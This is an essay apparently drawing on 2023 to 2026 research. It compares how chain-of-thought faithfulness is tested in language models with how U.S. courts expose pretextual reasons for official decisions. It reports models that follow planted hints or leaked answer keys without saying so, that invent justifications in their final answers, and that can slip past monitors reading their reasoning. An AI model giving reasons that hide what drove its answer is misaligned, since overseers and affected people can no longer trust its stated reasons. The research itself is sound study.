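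Their experiment also shows the opposite problem. They gave five small models yes-or-no tasks, such as spotting anachronisms in statements about history. Replacing the reasoning with dots flipped at most 20% of the answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with reasoning for the wrong answer flipped more than half of every model's answers on the anachronism task. These models didn't need the reasoning to reach the answer, but they followed bad reasoning when given it. Similarly, an official who was certain to refuse a claim might still approve it if a colleague slipped a mistaken memo into the file. The approval would show that memos can sway the official, but not whether the official's own memo would have produced the refusal.

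Truncation is therefore the better test of what produced an actual decision. *LIFT* (2025) also supports truncation, arguing that inserted text may be unnatural or inconsistent and so disturb the answer by itself. The paper also measures how much the log probability of the answer drops when the later steps are removed. If cutting the text lowers the probability of "refuse" from 95% to 55%, the answer is still "refuse", so counting unchanged answers would miss the effect.

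None of these scores is precise. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) tested its measures on two models, one of which was known to be more faithful, and the measure based on removing the reasoning rated the less faithful model as more faithful.

### How early the answer settles

Newer models write far longer chains of thought, often thousands of words where the 2023 model wrote about four sentences. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, applied truncation to four newer models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family and to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. They made each model answer before any reasoning and again after every sentence. The answer never changed in 87% to 99% of cases when the model had to pick the right software tool for a request, 50% to 68% of cases on multiple-choice questions, and only 8% to 31% of cases on mathematics problems with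 numerical answers.

The smallest Qwen3 model changed its answer in only 32% of cases, averaged over all the tasks and ignoring momentary flips. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports a similar pattern in five models, which wrote 41% to 52% of their reasoning after first reaching their final answer.

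Some of this later text is checking rather than explanation after the fact. A solicitor who rereads a contract and finds nothing wrong has still done something useful, because the second reading could have changed the advice. If the answer stays the same when the later text is cut off, that shows only that the check changed nothing this time.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, tried to distinguish real reasoning from reasoning for show in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They forced the models to answer early, and asked a second model to identify the answer from the chain of thought up to that point. On questions that mostly require recall, the forced answers were highly accurate from the start, but the second model couldn't identify the answer until later. The text still read like deliberation when the answer was already available. On graduate-level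 science questions, both accuracies rose at more similar rates. On a score where zero means they improved at the same rate, DeepSeek-R1 got 0.505 for the recall questions and 0.010 for the science questions. The contrast was smaller for GPT-OSS-120B, at 0.334 and 0.185.

So a model's written reasoning can produce its answer on one question but not on another. The wording is a partial clue to whether it did. Using probes that read a model's internal state, Boppana and colleagues found that steps in which DeepSeek-R1 backtracked or reconsidered were about twice as common when it had not been confident from the outset. But they couldn't reliably match individual steps of this kind to changes in the model's confidence at that moment.

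### Which steps look important

An appeal body that receives a chain of thought will want to find the step that determined the decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a reader can do this. In one example, a model working on a geometry problem stopped twice to check for an error. The two passages look almost equally important, but the first had no effect on the chance that the model would reach its final answer, while the second, where it found a wrong sign, raised that chance from about 52% to about 94%.

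They got these figures by resampling, having the model continue from each step 50 times and counting how often it reached the original final answer. They called a step consequential if adding it changed this share by more than ten percentage points and they were at least 95% confident of that. In a small Qwen3 model's answers to mathematics problems, only 1.8% of steps qualified. Hard competition problems almost always had at least one such step, while easier problems often had none.

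They then asked other language models to pick out the consequential steps from the text alone. The best judge scored about one-ninth of the maximum that measurement noise would allow. With special training, the judges reached roughly half of that maximum when the original answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. The judges were thus worse at finding the decisive step in sound reasoning, although wrong answers often depended on the step where the model announced the answer, which is an easy place to look.

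Resampling and truncation measure different things. A model may need to write out a calculation to reach an answer, even if it would reach the same answer however it continued. Du and colleagues would score that calculation as inconsequential because the model would nearly always have done it anyway. A low score therefore doesn't prove that a step was unnecessary.

### The thinking and the letter

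The person affected may never see the chain of thought. Many models write a long thinking text and then a separate, shorter answer for the user, and the two can give different reasons. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two texts in 12 open-weight models. The models answered exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key, and Young kept the 10,506 cases in which a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested. Words associated with the hint appeared only in the thinking in 55.4% of these cases, in both texts in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8%, and only in the answer in 0.5%.

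The share of thinking-only cases ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In the worst models, the answer was most often a single letter with no reasons. In more troubling cases, the model invented a justification. On one medical question, DeepSeek-R1's thinking supported the correct option, that diabetic patients get more urinary infections. But the model chose the option the hint pointed to, that mineral deposits are less likely to build up on these patients' catheters. It explained that diabetes dilutes the urine, an argument that appears nowhere in its thinking.

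The 55.4% is probably rough, because Young searched for keywords. Some, such as "source" and "pattern", could easily appear by chance in thousands of words of thinking, and a one-letter answer leaves out everything, not just the hint. But invented justifications don't depend on the keyword count, and they would matter a great deal to an agency. If it sent the applicant only the answer text, the reasons that came before the decision would stay in a log, and the letter would contain a rationalisation the same system wrote minutes later.

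### The argument from necessity

The best case for trusting written reasoning is that some problems are too hard for a model to solve without it. Emmons and colleagues made this argument in 2025, and Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues set it out before testing it in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026). If a model can't reach an answer without writing, it has no finished answer to rationalise when it begins. The text must then contain information that the answer needs, in a form people can read. This would explain why the striking failures had come from questions that models could answer at once. When Emmons and colleagues ran experiments in which the models did need to write, a second model reading the text detected nearly everything it was meant to find.

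Bürger and colleagues accept that necessary reasoning is not a rationalisation, but they doubt that it reveals everything that mattered. They counted reasoning as necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without it. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, diagnosed thyroid patients from 22 attributes, with ten possible conditions. They ran the model at least a thousand times with and without one attribute in the patient's file and compared the results.

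Suppose the model makes the right diagnosis in 50% of runs when the file gives the patient's sex and in 40% when it doesn't. Then at least 10 of every 50 correct diagnoses, or 20%, depended on that information. In cases where the reasoning was necessary, the actual share averaged at least 19% for sex and at least 24% for another attribute, a query about the drug thyroxine. The chains of thought almost never used either attribute as a reason.

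To test whether the patient's sex affected only the last step, when the model turned its reasoning into an answer, the researchers added the attribute only at the point where the answer had settled and left the earlier reasoning unchanged. The effect shrank to about 7% of its full size for sex and 14% for the thyroxine query, so most of the influence must have passed through the reasoning and biased it without being mentioned. Similarly, a claimant's accent can affect how an official weighs each piece of evidence, so that the official's findings do lead to the decision but never mention the accent.

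These models were small, with at most 31 billion parameters. The percentages describe large groups of runs, so they can't show whether sex affected a particular patient's diagnosis. The results still narrow the argument from necessity. When a model needs its written reasoning, the text is a cause of the answer and worth checking, but it may be incomplete. Bürger and colleagues suspect that the text will reliably reveal a factor only if the model has to work on that factor for many consecutive steps.

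### Which legal decisions need the writing

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) offers the rule of thumb that the more freely someone can alter a step without affecting the conclusion, the more trivial that step is. Most of the experiments use exam questions, so applying this to legal decisions takes some inference. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) uses eligibility for public benefits as its test case, where a statute sets the conditions and each one affects the outcome. A language model can read an applicant's file and write a plausible assessment, but nothing guarantees that it followed those conditions or would treat a similar case the same way.

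Many decisions depend on one fact in the file, such as whether the appeal arrived before the deadline, whether the applicant is over 60, or which office should handle a complaint. A capable model can very likely answer these questions without writing anything, much as the models that picked software tools mostly had their answer before they began writing. In such cases, an agency shouldn't present the chain of thought as the source of the decision. The applicant loses fairly little by this, since anyone can check the date or the age.

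Decisions at the other end need several dependent steps, such as calculating a payment from changing income, household size and earlier overpayments, or working out a time limit that has paused and restarted. These are closest to the mathematics problems, where early answers usually changed, so the written steps probably do help to produce the result. If an applicant is paid the wrong amount and finds a wrong figure in the steps, there is a good chance that figure caused the error.

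It is less clear whether a model needs written reasoning for judgement calls, such as whether an account is credible or a hardship exceptional. The most similar tasks in the experiments suggest that models can often make such judgements without it. When Cox and colleagues asked whether someone's social behaviour was acceptable, reasoning changed accuracy by less than three percentage points in all five models. On logic problems, it raised one of those models' accuracy from 65% to 90%. Du and colleagues had a small model judge whether the narrator of an anecdote was in the wrong, and 42% of its answers contained no consequential step. Real case files are much longer than these questions, and a model may need to take notes to process one. But English courts have insisted on reasons for judgements of this sort, including a prisoner's minimum term in Doody and a stadium on protected land in Oakley.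 These may be the decisions in which a model's written reasons have the least to do with its answer.

Legal arguments allow a more direct test. *Cited but Not Consulted* keeps the facts of a case fixed but swaps the authority the model has to apply (a treaty provision, precedent or contractual duty) for an unrelated one. If the verdict stays the same, the model probably didn't base it on the authority it cited. The paper also examines the model's internal state at the end of each sentence to see when it settled on a verdict.

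An agency could run the truncation test on a sample of its own past cases, and would have to repeat it whenever it changed models. The 2023 results suggest that which tasks require written reasoning changes as models improve. One model may need to write out a benefit calculation step by step, while its successor can do it at once and still produce a chain of thought that looks the same.

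## How courts infer that a stated reason is a pretext

An agency can cut a model's reasoning short and see whether the answer changes, but a judge who doubts an official's reason has to rely on documents, testimony and how the official treated similar cases. American judges also start from a presumption in the official's favour.

### The presumption of regularity

*When Government Gets It Right* (Kranz, 2025) describes the presumption of regularity as "the assumption that the government follows the rules and tells the truth". Courts ordinarily trust what an agency tells them about the process it followed, the material it relied on and its reasons.

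The leading case on when courts may stop trusting a stated reason is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971). The Secretary of Transportation had approved a six-lane motorway through Overton Park in Memphis, which would have destroyed 26 of the park's 342 acres and cut off its zoo. Federal law allowed spending on such a road only if there was no "feasible and prudent" alternative. The Secretary never explained why he thought there was none, and opponents claimed that he had simply gone along with the city council. The government responded with affidavits, written for the lawsuit, stating that he had made the decision himself and that it was supportable.

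Justice Marshall held that the presumption applied to the decision but did not protect it from "a thorough, probing, in-depth review". He rejected the affidavits as post-hoc rationalisations and told the trial court to examine the full administrative record. If the record did not show what the Secretary had considered, the court could make the officials involved testify. Judges normally avoid such questioning under United States v. Morgan (1941). If an official made findings at the time of the decision, a challenger must make a "strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before the official can be questioned.

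Oddly, the court could question the Secretary's officials fairly easily because he had written nothing. If he had signed a page of invented reasons when he made the decision, his opponents would have needed strong evidence of bad faith before anyone had to answer their questions. The rule encourages officials to write down their reasons and spares them from testifying whenever someone dislikes a decision. But the best evidence of bad faith is usually in files that a challenger can't get without first showing bad faith.

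Thorlin (2021) argues in *Can Agencies Lie?* that until 2019 courts tacitly allowed agencies to lie. In Center for Auto Safety v. Peck (1985), an appeals court upheld an agency's rule even though part of the analysis seemed to come from "someone who had not the slightest idea what he was talking about". One exception came in 2009, when a trial judge found that the Food and Drug Administration had not acted in good faith on emergency contraception. According to Lisa Heinzerling, whom Eidelson cites, the agency's dissembling came to light only because the judge had let the challengers look beyond the administrative record.

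### The citizenship question

In March 2018 Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask everyone whether they were American citizens. His only stated reason was that the Justice Department had asked for detailed citizenship data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and advocacy groups sued, fearing that households with noncitizens would not respond and that the census would undercount them.

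The U.S. Supreme Court's *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) describes how Ross's account came apart. Soon after the government filed the administrative record, the Justice Department's lawyers pressed Ross to add a second memorandum. In it he disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017, and that his department had asked whether the Justice Department would request it. The trial judge ordered the government to complete the record, which added more than 12,000 pages of internal material, and allowed the challengers to gather evidence from outside it. Chief Justice Roberts drew these facts from the result:

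- Ross began working towards the question about a week after taking office. Nothing in the record suggested that he had voting rights in mind.
- His director of policy did not know why he wanted the question, but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale".
- The director tried to get a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from the Justice Department's immigration office. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act, and neither attempt worked.
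- He then had staff look into whether Ross could add the question without any request. Commerce staff also suggested trying the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division.
- The division showed interest only after Ross contacted the Attorney General himself.
- Its letter drew heavily on contributions from Commerce staff and advisers. It specifically requested a census question, when an ordinary request would have been for better data.
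- The Justice Department then declined to discuss other ways of getting the data with the Census Bureau.

Roberts accepted that no single step was improper. New secretaries arrive with policies in mind, sound out other agencies and ask lawyers for a legal basis. But he could not reconcile the whole sequence with the stated reason. If voting rights had been the real reason, someone would probably have mentioned them at the start, and the department that needed the data would have cared about the best way to get it. He held that the only reason Ross had given "seems to have been contrived". Borrowing a line from Judge Friendly, he wrote that judges are "not required to exhibit a naiveté from which ordinary citizens are ...". He sent the decision back to the Commerce Department, and the census went ahead without the question.

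Ross's explanation failed only because it did not account for his decision. In the same opinion, with a different majority, Roberts held that the reason, taken at face value, passed the State Farm test. The Census Bureau had wanted to rely on existing government records, which would have left it to estimate the citizenship of about 35 million people. Adding the citizenship question would have reduced that number to 13.8 million, and Ross was entitled to prefer the more complete data.

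The Court also said that judges may not reject a stated reason just because the official had other, undisclosed reasons, since politics and public relations routinely affect policy without being mentioned. Justice Thomas, who dissented, read the ruling to cover only cases where the stated reason played no part. On that reading, Ross's explanation would have survived if he had mainly wanted the question for some electoral purpose but had cared a little about voting rights.

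Showing that a stated reason is false takes less evidence than identifying the true one, and the Court did not identify the true one here. The trial judge had concluded only that the real reason was unknown and had nothing to do with voting rights. Just Security's *Principle Over Pretext* notes that the ruling did not consider newly discovered evidence of political and racial motives, which had led an appeals court to reopen a related case in Maryland.

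### Thomas's objection

Thomas, joined by Justices Gorsuch and Kavanaugh, wrote that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He warned that opponents of almost any important policy can allege bad motives, and that if evidence this thin was enough, review could become "an endless morass of discovery and policy disputes". He also complained that the trial judge had relied on the current Justice Department's supposed lack of interest in voting rights, so the same memorandum might have survived under another administration.

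The case gives Thorlin's fear of fishing expeditions some support. Roberts agreed that the trial judge had allowed outside evidence too early, and approved it only because the 12,000 pages later justified most of it. But those pages belonged in the administrative record from the start, and the trial judge found that they were enough on their own to prove pretext. Judges may therefore be able to expose many pretexts by insisting on complete records, without questioning anyone. Thorlin would still require challengers to make an initial showing of bad faith before they could seek further evidence.

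### Making an employer commit to a reason

Pretext was new to administrative law in 2019, but courts had been looking for it in discrimination cases for decades, because employers who discriminate rarely admit it. The standard method comes from the Supreme Court's decision in McDonnell Douglas Corp. v. Green (1973).

Percy Green, a black mechanic and civil rights activist, lost his job at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in 1964 when it cut its workforce. He accused the company of racism and joined a protest that blocked the roads to its plant with stalled cars. The next year the company advertised for mechanics and turned him down, citing his unlawful protests. The Court set out three steps:

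1. The applicant shows that he belongs to a racial minority, that he was qualified for a job the employer wanted to fill, that the employer rejected him, and that it went on looking for people with his qualifications. This rules out the most common innocent explanations.
2. The employer states a legitimate reason. Under a later decision, Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine (1981), it does not have to prove that this was the real one.
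3. The applicant gets the chance to show that the reason is a pretext.

The employer can easily satisfy the second step, but doing so commits it to a reason that the applicant can test. One test the Court suggested was whether the company had kept or rehired white workers who had done something comparably serious. The company could refuse to employ people who had acted unlawfully against it, as long as it applied that policy to everyone. Green lost when the case went back to the lower courts, because they found that the company's reason was genuine.

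An employee who disproves the employer's stated reason can still lose, because the employer may have lied to hide a grudge, favouritism or an embarrassing mistake rather than discrimination. In St. Mary's Honor Center v. Hicks (1993), the trial judge disbelieved the reasons given for dismissing a black supervisor but thought a personal grudge might explain the dismissal. The Supreme Court held that a false reason permits a finding of discrimination but does not require one.

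### Comparing jurors

A comparator is a person or case that matches the one in dispute in every respect the stated reason makes relevant. If an employer says it dismissed someone for lateness, the comparator is a colleague who was late just as often. Good comparators are hard to find in most workplaces, but jury selection produces many, because the same prosecutor judges dozens of people within days or weeks and a transcript preserves their answers. American prosecutors may strike, or reject, a limited number of prospective jurors without explanation. But since Batson v. Kentucky (1986), a prosecutor whose strikes look racially motivated has had to give a neutral reason, and the judge then decides whether it is genuine.

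In Miller-El v. Dretke (2005), a death penalty case from Dallas, prosecutors had struck 10 of the 11 eligible black jurors. They said they removed one man, Billy Jean Fields, because he would not vote for death if the defendant might be rehabilitated. But Fields had said he could vote for death regardless, and the prosecutors had accepted white jurors who expressed more doubt. Texas objected that none of these white jurors matched Fields in every respect. Justice Souter replied that jurors "are not products of a set of cookie cutters", and that demanding an identical match would make the rule against race-based strikes useless.

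The prosecutors also gave 53% of the black panel members, but only 6% of the white members, a graphic description of an execution before asking for their views on the death penalty. People who have just heard such a description are more likely to hesitate, and hesitation is an acceptable reason to strike a juror.

In Flowers v. Mississippi (2019), a more extreme case, the same lead prosecutor tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same four murders. Across those trials, the state struck 41 of the 42 black jurors it could have struck. At the sixth trial it struck five of six, after asking those five a total of 145 questions. It asked the 11 white jurors who served a total of 12. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for the majority, reasoned that a prosecutor who questions someone at length can usually find a reason to strike them. Justice Thomas, in dissent, argued that the black jurors needed more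 questioning because they had closer ties to the Flowers family and to witnesses. The majority accepted this in part, but white jurors who also knew people in the case had not been questioned that way.

Uneven questioning makes jurors harder to compare. If a prosecutor asks one juror roughly 29 questions and another roughly one, a court can't tell whether the second juror had the same faults as the first. Researchers testing a language model can avoid this problem by changing only one fact in the input, which gives them an exact comparator.

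In Foster v. Chatman (2016), the Court had the prosecutors' own notes as well. At Timothy Foster's 1987 trial in Georgia, prosecutors struck all four eligible black jurors. Nearly 20 years later, his lawyers obtained the prosecution's file. It contained a list with the black jurors' names highlighted in green, and another headed "definite NO's" that named six people, the first five of them black. The lead prosecutor had given 11 reasons for striking Marilyn Garrett, one of the four black jurors, including that she was too young at 34. But he had accepted eight white people under 36, one of whom was 21 and served on the jury. He had also told the trial judge that he nearly accepted Garrett, although she was on the "definite NO's" list.

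### When the explanation changes

Foster also shows how courts test explanations that change over time. They put the versions in date order, ask whether the later one expands on the earlier one or replaces it, and check both against the facts. The prosecutor told the trial judge that his concern about another black juror, Eddie Hood, was that Hood's son was close to the defendant's age. At a later hearing, he said the "bottom line" was that Hood belonged to the Church of Christ, which he said opposed the death penalty. But he had accepted white jurors with sons of a similar age, and a document in his file recorded that the church left the death penalty to each member's conscience. Roberts acknowledged that the prosecutor might have misspoken on one occasion, but in that case one of the two main reasons should have held up, and neither did.

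Under Chenery, a court ignores an agency's late reason, but in a discrimination case a late reason becomes evidence that the first one was false. When defence lawyers in Miller-El pointed out that the prosecutors had misdescribed Fields's views, the prosecutors said they were also worried about his brother's criminal record, which they had hardly asked him about. The Supreme Court said the new explanation "reeks of afterthought".

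A new explanation can have an innocent cause. People forget, and lawyers often draw out details that a busy manager left out of a short letter. Checking for consistency may therefore count against an honest person with a poor memory, and it will not catch someone who tells the same lie every time.

### Would the decision have been the same?

Sometimes a decision has both a good reason and a forbidden one. In Mt. Healthy City School District Board of Education v. Doyle (1977), an Ohio school board declined to renew teacher Fred Doyle's contract. It cited two examples of his behaviour: he had made obscene gestures to two students, and he had told a radio station about the school's new dress code for teachers. The trial court held that Doyle must get his job back because his call to the radio station, which the Constitution protected, had played a substantial part in the decision.

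The Supreme Court thought this could leave him better off than if he had never made the call, since the board might have dropped him for the gestures alone. It set a two-step test. The employee must first show that the protected conduct was a motivating factor. The employer can still win by showing, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have made the same decision without that conduct. The board won when the case went back to the lower courts.

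At the second step, the judge has to decide whether the outcome would have been the same without one factor, based on past practice, the treatment of people in similar situations, and evidence from the party that benefits if the answer is yes. The test also reveals little about whether an explanation was complete, because a factor can play a real part in a decision that would have come out the same without it. Congress recognised this for job discrimination in 1991. An employer that lets race or sex play a part in a decision now breaks the law even if it would have made the same decision anyway, although a court can't then award damages or reinstatement.

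### Why a false reason should matter

When an employer gives a false reason to hide racial discrimination, the hidden reason is itself illegal. Nobody proved that Ross had an illegal reason for adding the citizenship question, and the Court agreed that he could have added it on the grounds he gave. It is less obvious, then, why giving a false reason was enough for the Court to reject his decision.

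Eidelson argues that the rule against pretexts protects political accountability. On his reading, Roberts used the census and DACA cases to reject three kinds of explanation that let a government avoid the political consequences of what it does. An after-the-fact reason arrives when the public has stopped paying attention. A blame-passing reason, such as Duke's claim that the law left her no choice on DACA, directs people's anger at Congress or the courts. A pretext leads the public to judge a decision by a motive that the officials didn't have. Roberts wrote that agencies must offer "genuine justifications" that courts "and the interested public" can examine. According to Eidelson, the Court had never before given the public a place in this requirement. If the rule existed only to help judges, the Court would naturally have asked Ross for his real reasons and reviewed those, but on Eidelson's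 account the public had already been harmed.

Eidelson's theory supports a stricter test than the one Thomas described. Eidelson imagines someone with a contagious illness who skips a visit to a relative in a nursing home. They say they stayed away because of the infection, and that was one of their reasons, but they would have gone despite it if their cable television had been out. The relative has still been misled about what the decision meant. So Eidelson would require the agency to have regarded its stated reason as sufficient without the reasons it concealed. This closely resembles the question in Mt. Healthy, but here it tests whether an explanation is honest.

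Eidelson takes several objections to this approach seriously. One is that the Administrative Procedure Act does not mention helping voters to assign blame. Another is that few voters read decision memoranda, although Eidelson replies that journalists and opponents can exploit any gap between the official reason and the public one. A third is that courts so rarely look outside the record that they will miss most lies. Government lawyers may matter more than judges here, because they are reluctant to make false statements in court. They prompted Ross's revealing second memorandum. In 2020 the government also abandoned a policy that kept New York residents out of trusted-traveller programmes, after its lawyers learned that the stated rationale was factually wrong.

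Jennifer Chacón, whom Eidelson quotes, raises the most troubling objection. Roberts's census opinion never mentions Hispanics or Latinos, although critics believed the question was meant to reduce their political power. A court that treats the problem as poor explanation can avoid saying what the concealed reason probably was. Eidelson accepts this, but thinks that without the pretext ruling the Court would have upheld the question.

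### Pretext findings in 2025 and 2026

Thomas hoped the census ruling would be "a ticket good for this day and this train only", but judges have since used the ruling often, especially against the second Trump administration. Just Security's *The "Presumption of Regularity" in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) counted more than 35 cases by mid-September 2025 in which courts distrusted the government's information or representations, and more than 60 by 20 November. Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action* put the count at 90 by March 2026. Not all of these are findings of pretext, because judges can distrust government statements that have nothing to do with its reasons. The count also doesn't show how often judges believed the government.

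Challengers had one success in a case about mass layoffs at the Department of Education. The government said it wanted to improve efficiency. A federal court in Massachusetts compared this with officials' public statements that they intended to shut the department down. In February 2026 it ordered the government to complete the record and allowed a narrow search for the true rationale. But the Supreme Court had let the layoffs go ahead in July 2025 while the case continued, so many of the employees had left before the search began.

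The essay suggests that such evidence has become easier to find because senior officials, including the president, now often announce their aims openly, while the agencies that carry them out give dull technical reasons. Earlier officials were generally careful not to reveal improper motives in public. Judges have also found that the administration retaliated against law firms and Harvard University. The plaintiffs in those cases did not need the census ruling's more novel idea, because punishing protected speech is unlawful in itself.

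The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) considered pretext again in Trump v. Cook, decided on 29 June. President Trump had tried to remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, over allegations about mortgage applications she had made before taking office. The law allows removal only "for cause". Roberts wrote that the key issue was whether the alleged cause truly implied unfitness for the job or was just an effort to get a more congenial replacement. He repeated the line about naiveté and warned that otherwise any past misstep "could provide a ready pretext". The Court ruled against the government because Cook had received no proper notice of the charges and no chance to answer them, without finding that the allegations were a pretext.

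Kavanaugh, who had joined Thomas's dissent in the census case, joined the majority this time. At the hearing, he worried that if courts could not review removals, presidents would be encouraged to "find something and just put that on a piece of paper". His opinion in Flowers had described the same danger, that someone who has already chosen a target will search until they find a reason.

Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court's Rejection of the "Presumption of Regularity"* offers two readings of Cook. Under the first, which it favours, courts can now examine a president's motives. Under the second, they only ask whether the alleged misconduct is serious enough to count as cause. The second seems at least as plausible, because a demanding definition of cause defeats weak pretexts without examining the president's motives. The New Digest's *Cooking Up A Mess* also reads Cook as asserting a power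 to review presidents for pretext, but calls that power "loose, unstructured" and potentially destabilising.

The argument often fails. In a 2021 environmental case, a judge in Washington quoted the line about naiveté and still held that the challengers had not overcome the presumption. The Supreme Court has repeatedly let the administration's policies take effect while lawsuits continued, despite claims of irregular conduct. It also avoided deciding whether officials had skipped required steps when they ended protection from deportation for Haitians and Syrians.

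### What each kind of evidence is worth

Courts usually combine several of these kinds of evidence, since each has an innocent explanation when it appears alone.

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Order of events, as with the census question | The official wanted the result before anyone raised the stated reason | Officials can hold an honest policy preference first and look for support later |
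| Internal files, as in Foster | What the deciders noticed, and whether it fits what they told the court | Staff notes may not reflect the decider's view, and careful people write little down |
| Comparators, as in Miller-El | The stated reason did not lead to the same treatment of others | No two people are identical, and an unnoticed difference may explain the result |
| Uneven questioning, as in Flowers | The decider was searching for a reason | Some people's earlier answers call for more questions |
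| A pattern across many decisions, such as 41 strikes out of 42 | An unstated factor probably affects the decisions as a group | Something that tends to accompany the factor may be the cause, and any one decision may be an exception |
| Shifting explanations, as with Hood | The first reason was probably not the main one | Honest people forget and misspeak, while a consistent liar passes |
| Public statements, as with the Education Department | Officials had a different aim from the one they gave the court | Politicians exaggerate, and the speaker may not be the person who decided |
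| Same-decision evidence, as in Mt. Healthy | Whether removing one factor would have changed the result | It often comes from the party that benefits, and a factor can contribute without changing the result |

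## Changing one fact at a time to find the reasons a model leaves out

In court, even a good comparator, such as a white juror in Miller-El, is a different person from the one who was struck. In a counterfactual test, a language model can decide the same file twice, in separate sessions, with only one fact changed. If the decision changes, either that fact or chance made the difference, and the two explanations show whether the model cited that fact as a reason.

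*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) uses a simple version of this method. A model rates how urgent an emergency patient's case is from a written description, then rates the same description with one phrase added, for example about the patient's housing or insurance. The prompt tells the model to consider only clinical severity, and the clinical facts stay the same, so the rating should not change. Models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same description can get two different ratings. To prevent this, the researchers turned the randomness off.

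### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to test questions, such as a suggestion from a supposed expert, that pointed towards a particular answer. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that the models systematically followed these hints without mentioning them in their chains of thought. The researcher knows which answer each hint favours, so if a model switches to that answer when the hint is added, the hint is the likely cause.

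In 2025 Chen, Benton and colleagues put six types of hint into multiple-choice questions for two reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that disclosed it, so length is not evidence of full disclosure. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models followed a hint but wrote that they had seen none.

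Young used the same six types of hint on 12 open-weight models. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then once with each type of hint, which always pointed to the same wrong option. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the chain of thought relied on the hint. One type of hint merely moved the target option to the top of the list and rarely changed an answer. The other five gave these results:

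| What the hint claimed | Answers it changed | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this letter | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% |

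The models disclosed rule-breaking more often than deference. This is a concern for public bodies because their files are full of earlier decisions and senior colleagues' opinions, which a model might defer to without saying so. Disclosure rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's size was a poor predictor of its rate.

These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. Young got 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the 2025 figure, and suggests that more explicit hints, an updated model and a broader standard of acknowledgement may explain the gap. A companion study, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), applied three methods to the same 10,276 changed answers. Claude's judgements gave 69.7%, a keyword search gave 74.4%, and a keyword search backed by a panel of three models gave 82.6%.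 The results differed most for the professor hint, with 97.3% from the combined method and 53.9% from Claude. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, but a response can mention the professor's opinion without identifying it as a reason for the answer.

Some answers may also change by chance, since a model whose answer varies among four options can happen to pick the hinted one. *CRoS* (2026) reduces this risk by using open-ended questions that the model answered correctly without the hint and hints that suggest a wrong answer.

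A more basic problem with hints is that the strongest models increasingly ignore them. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the vanishing signal problem. It reports that Claude Opus 4 began to ignore hints reliably, and that Anthropic retired the measure for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Young's open-weight models still followed between 20% and 45% of hints on average. When a model ignores the hints, researchers have no changed answers to examine, so the result doesn't show that the model's explanations are faithful.

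### Explanations that mention everything

A model could get a perfect score on the hint test by repeating the whole question in its explanation. It would then mention every hint that changed its answer, along with everything that didn't. Officials can do something similar by reciting the entire file and saying they considered all of it.

Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) close this loophole in *Faithfulness of LLM Self-Explanations for Commonsense Tasks*. They insert a word into a question and record whether the answer changed and whether the explanation mentions the word. The simple counterfactual test uses only the cases where the answer changed and calculates the share of explanations that mention the word. Their correlational test uses all the cases and measures whether explanations mention the inserted word more often when it changed the answer than when it didn't.

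Suppose a researcher inserts 100 words and 10 of them change the answer. Two models each mention 8 of those 10, so both score 80% on the simple test. But the first model mentions only 9 of the 90 words that had no effect, while the second mentions 72.

| | Mentioned, of 10 that changed the answer | Mentioned, of 90 that did not | Simple score | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective model | 8 | 9 | 80% | 0.56 |
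| Wordy model | 8 | 72 | 80% | 0 |

The wordy model mentions 80% of the words whether or not they mattered, so a reader can't tell from its explanations which ones did. The test measures correlation with the phi coefficient, which compares two yes-or-no variables and runs from -1 to 1. An earlier version instead used the change in the probabilities of the possible answers. That version can detect an influence too weak to change the answer, but companies don't always disclose the probabilities. Siegel and colleagues found that the phi version explained 92% of the variation in the earlier version, while the original counterfactual test explained only 6%.

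The study tested 62 models with up to 72 billion parameters by inserting random adjectives and adverbs into common-sense questions. Larger models scored higher. Models with extra training to follow instructions were not clearly more faithful than models that imitated human explanations, and much of the difference came from the length of the explanations. Longer explanations mentioned more of the inserted words, whether or not those words affected the answer. An agency could therefore raise its model's disclosure rate by asking for longer letters, without giving applicants a better idea of what decided their case.

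### The same résumé under two names

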